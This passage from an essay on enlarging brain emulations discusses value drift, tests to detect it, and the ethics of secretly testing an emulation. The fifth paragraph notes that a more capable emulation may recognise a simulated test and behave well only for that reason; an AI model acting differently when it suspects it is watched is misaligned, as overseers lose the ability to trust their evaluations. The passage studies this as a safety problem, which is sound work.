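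Commercial pressure would push emulations beyond uniform enlargement. The thread imagines an employer, "the Boss", who wants emulated workers to be more productive and focused, and would rather they weren't persons, so that he owed them nothing. He has no reason to stop at enlarging their brains uniformly, since reducing a worker's interest in companionship might be cheaper than giving her more neurons.

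### Tests that could detect drift

Emulation would allow a controlled experiment on brain enlargement, which the evolution of apes and humans did not provide. The operators could save the emulation, make two copies, enlarge one and give both the same experiences for a year. The copies would start with identical genes, upbringing and memories. If the operators also ran an enlarged copy whose new neurons couldn't learn, they could separate the effect of size from the effect of training. They would learn more about how enlargement affects motives from a few such comparisons than from all the evidence on apes.

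Anyone enlarging an emulation would first have to check that the original copy was faithful. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes two standards. One requires a simulation to predict the future state of the brain and body within a set margin of error. The other is an embodied Turing test, which an animal simulated in a virtual environment passes if observers can't distinguish it from the living one. Neither standard is enough after enlargement, because a more capable emulation should behave differently from the original. If it solves in a minute a problem that used to take it a week, it no longer matches the original, even if its motives haven't changed.

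Tests for drift therefore need to depend as little as possible on ability. The operators could offer the emulation simple choices and measure how much it gives up for each thing it wants, such as how much of its own comfort it will trade for a stranger's. They could adapt the experiment in which children's pupils relaxed once someone was helped, no matter who helped. They could also switch off the new neurons for an hour. If an emulation that had become indifferent to its friends then cared about them again, the cause would probably be what the new neurons had learned, and the older drives would still be there.

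The choices should also include temptations that only a more capable mind would face, because Ana and Ben look the same until they can lie to millions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a proposal by Arnold and Scheutz to test an AI's behaviour continually in simulated ethical situations, so that its operators catch misbehaviour early. But a more intelligent emulation is more likely to realise that a situation is simulated and to behave well for that reason. It would help to start the tests while the emulation is only slightly enlarged, and to check its simulated brain activity as well as its choices.

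These tests could also wrong the emulation. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. When Emma becomes intelligent enough to trigger safety rules, OpenMind secretly places her in virtual situations to see what she would do if her values conflicted with humanity's interests. If Emma is conscious, the company is deceiving someone who may be frightened or distressed by what she thinks is happening. OpenMind could ask for her consent in advance, but then she would have reason to suspect that any real emergency was a test.
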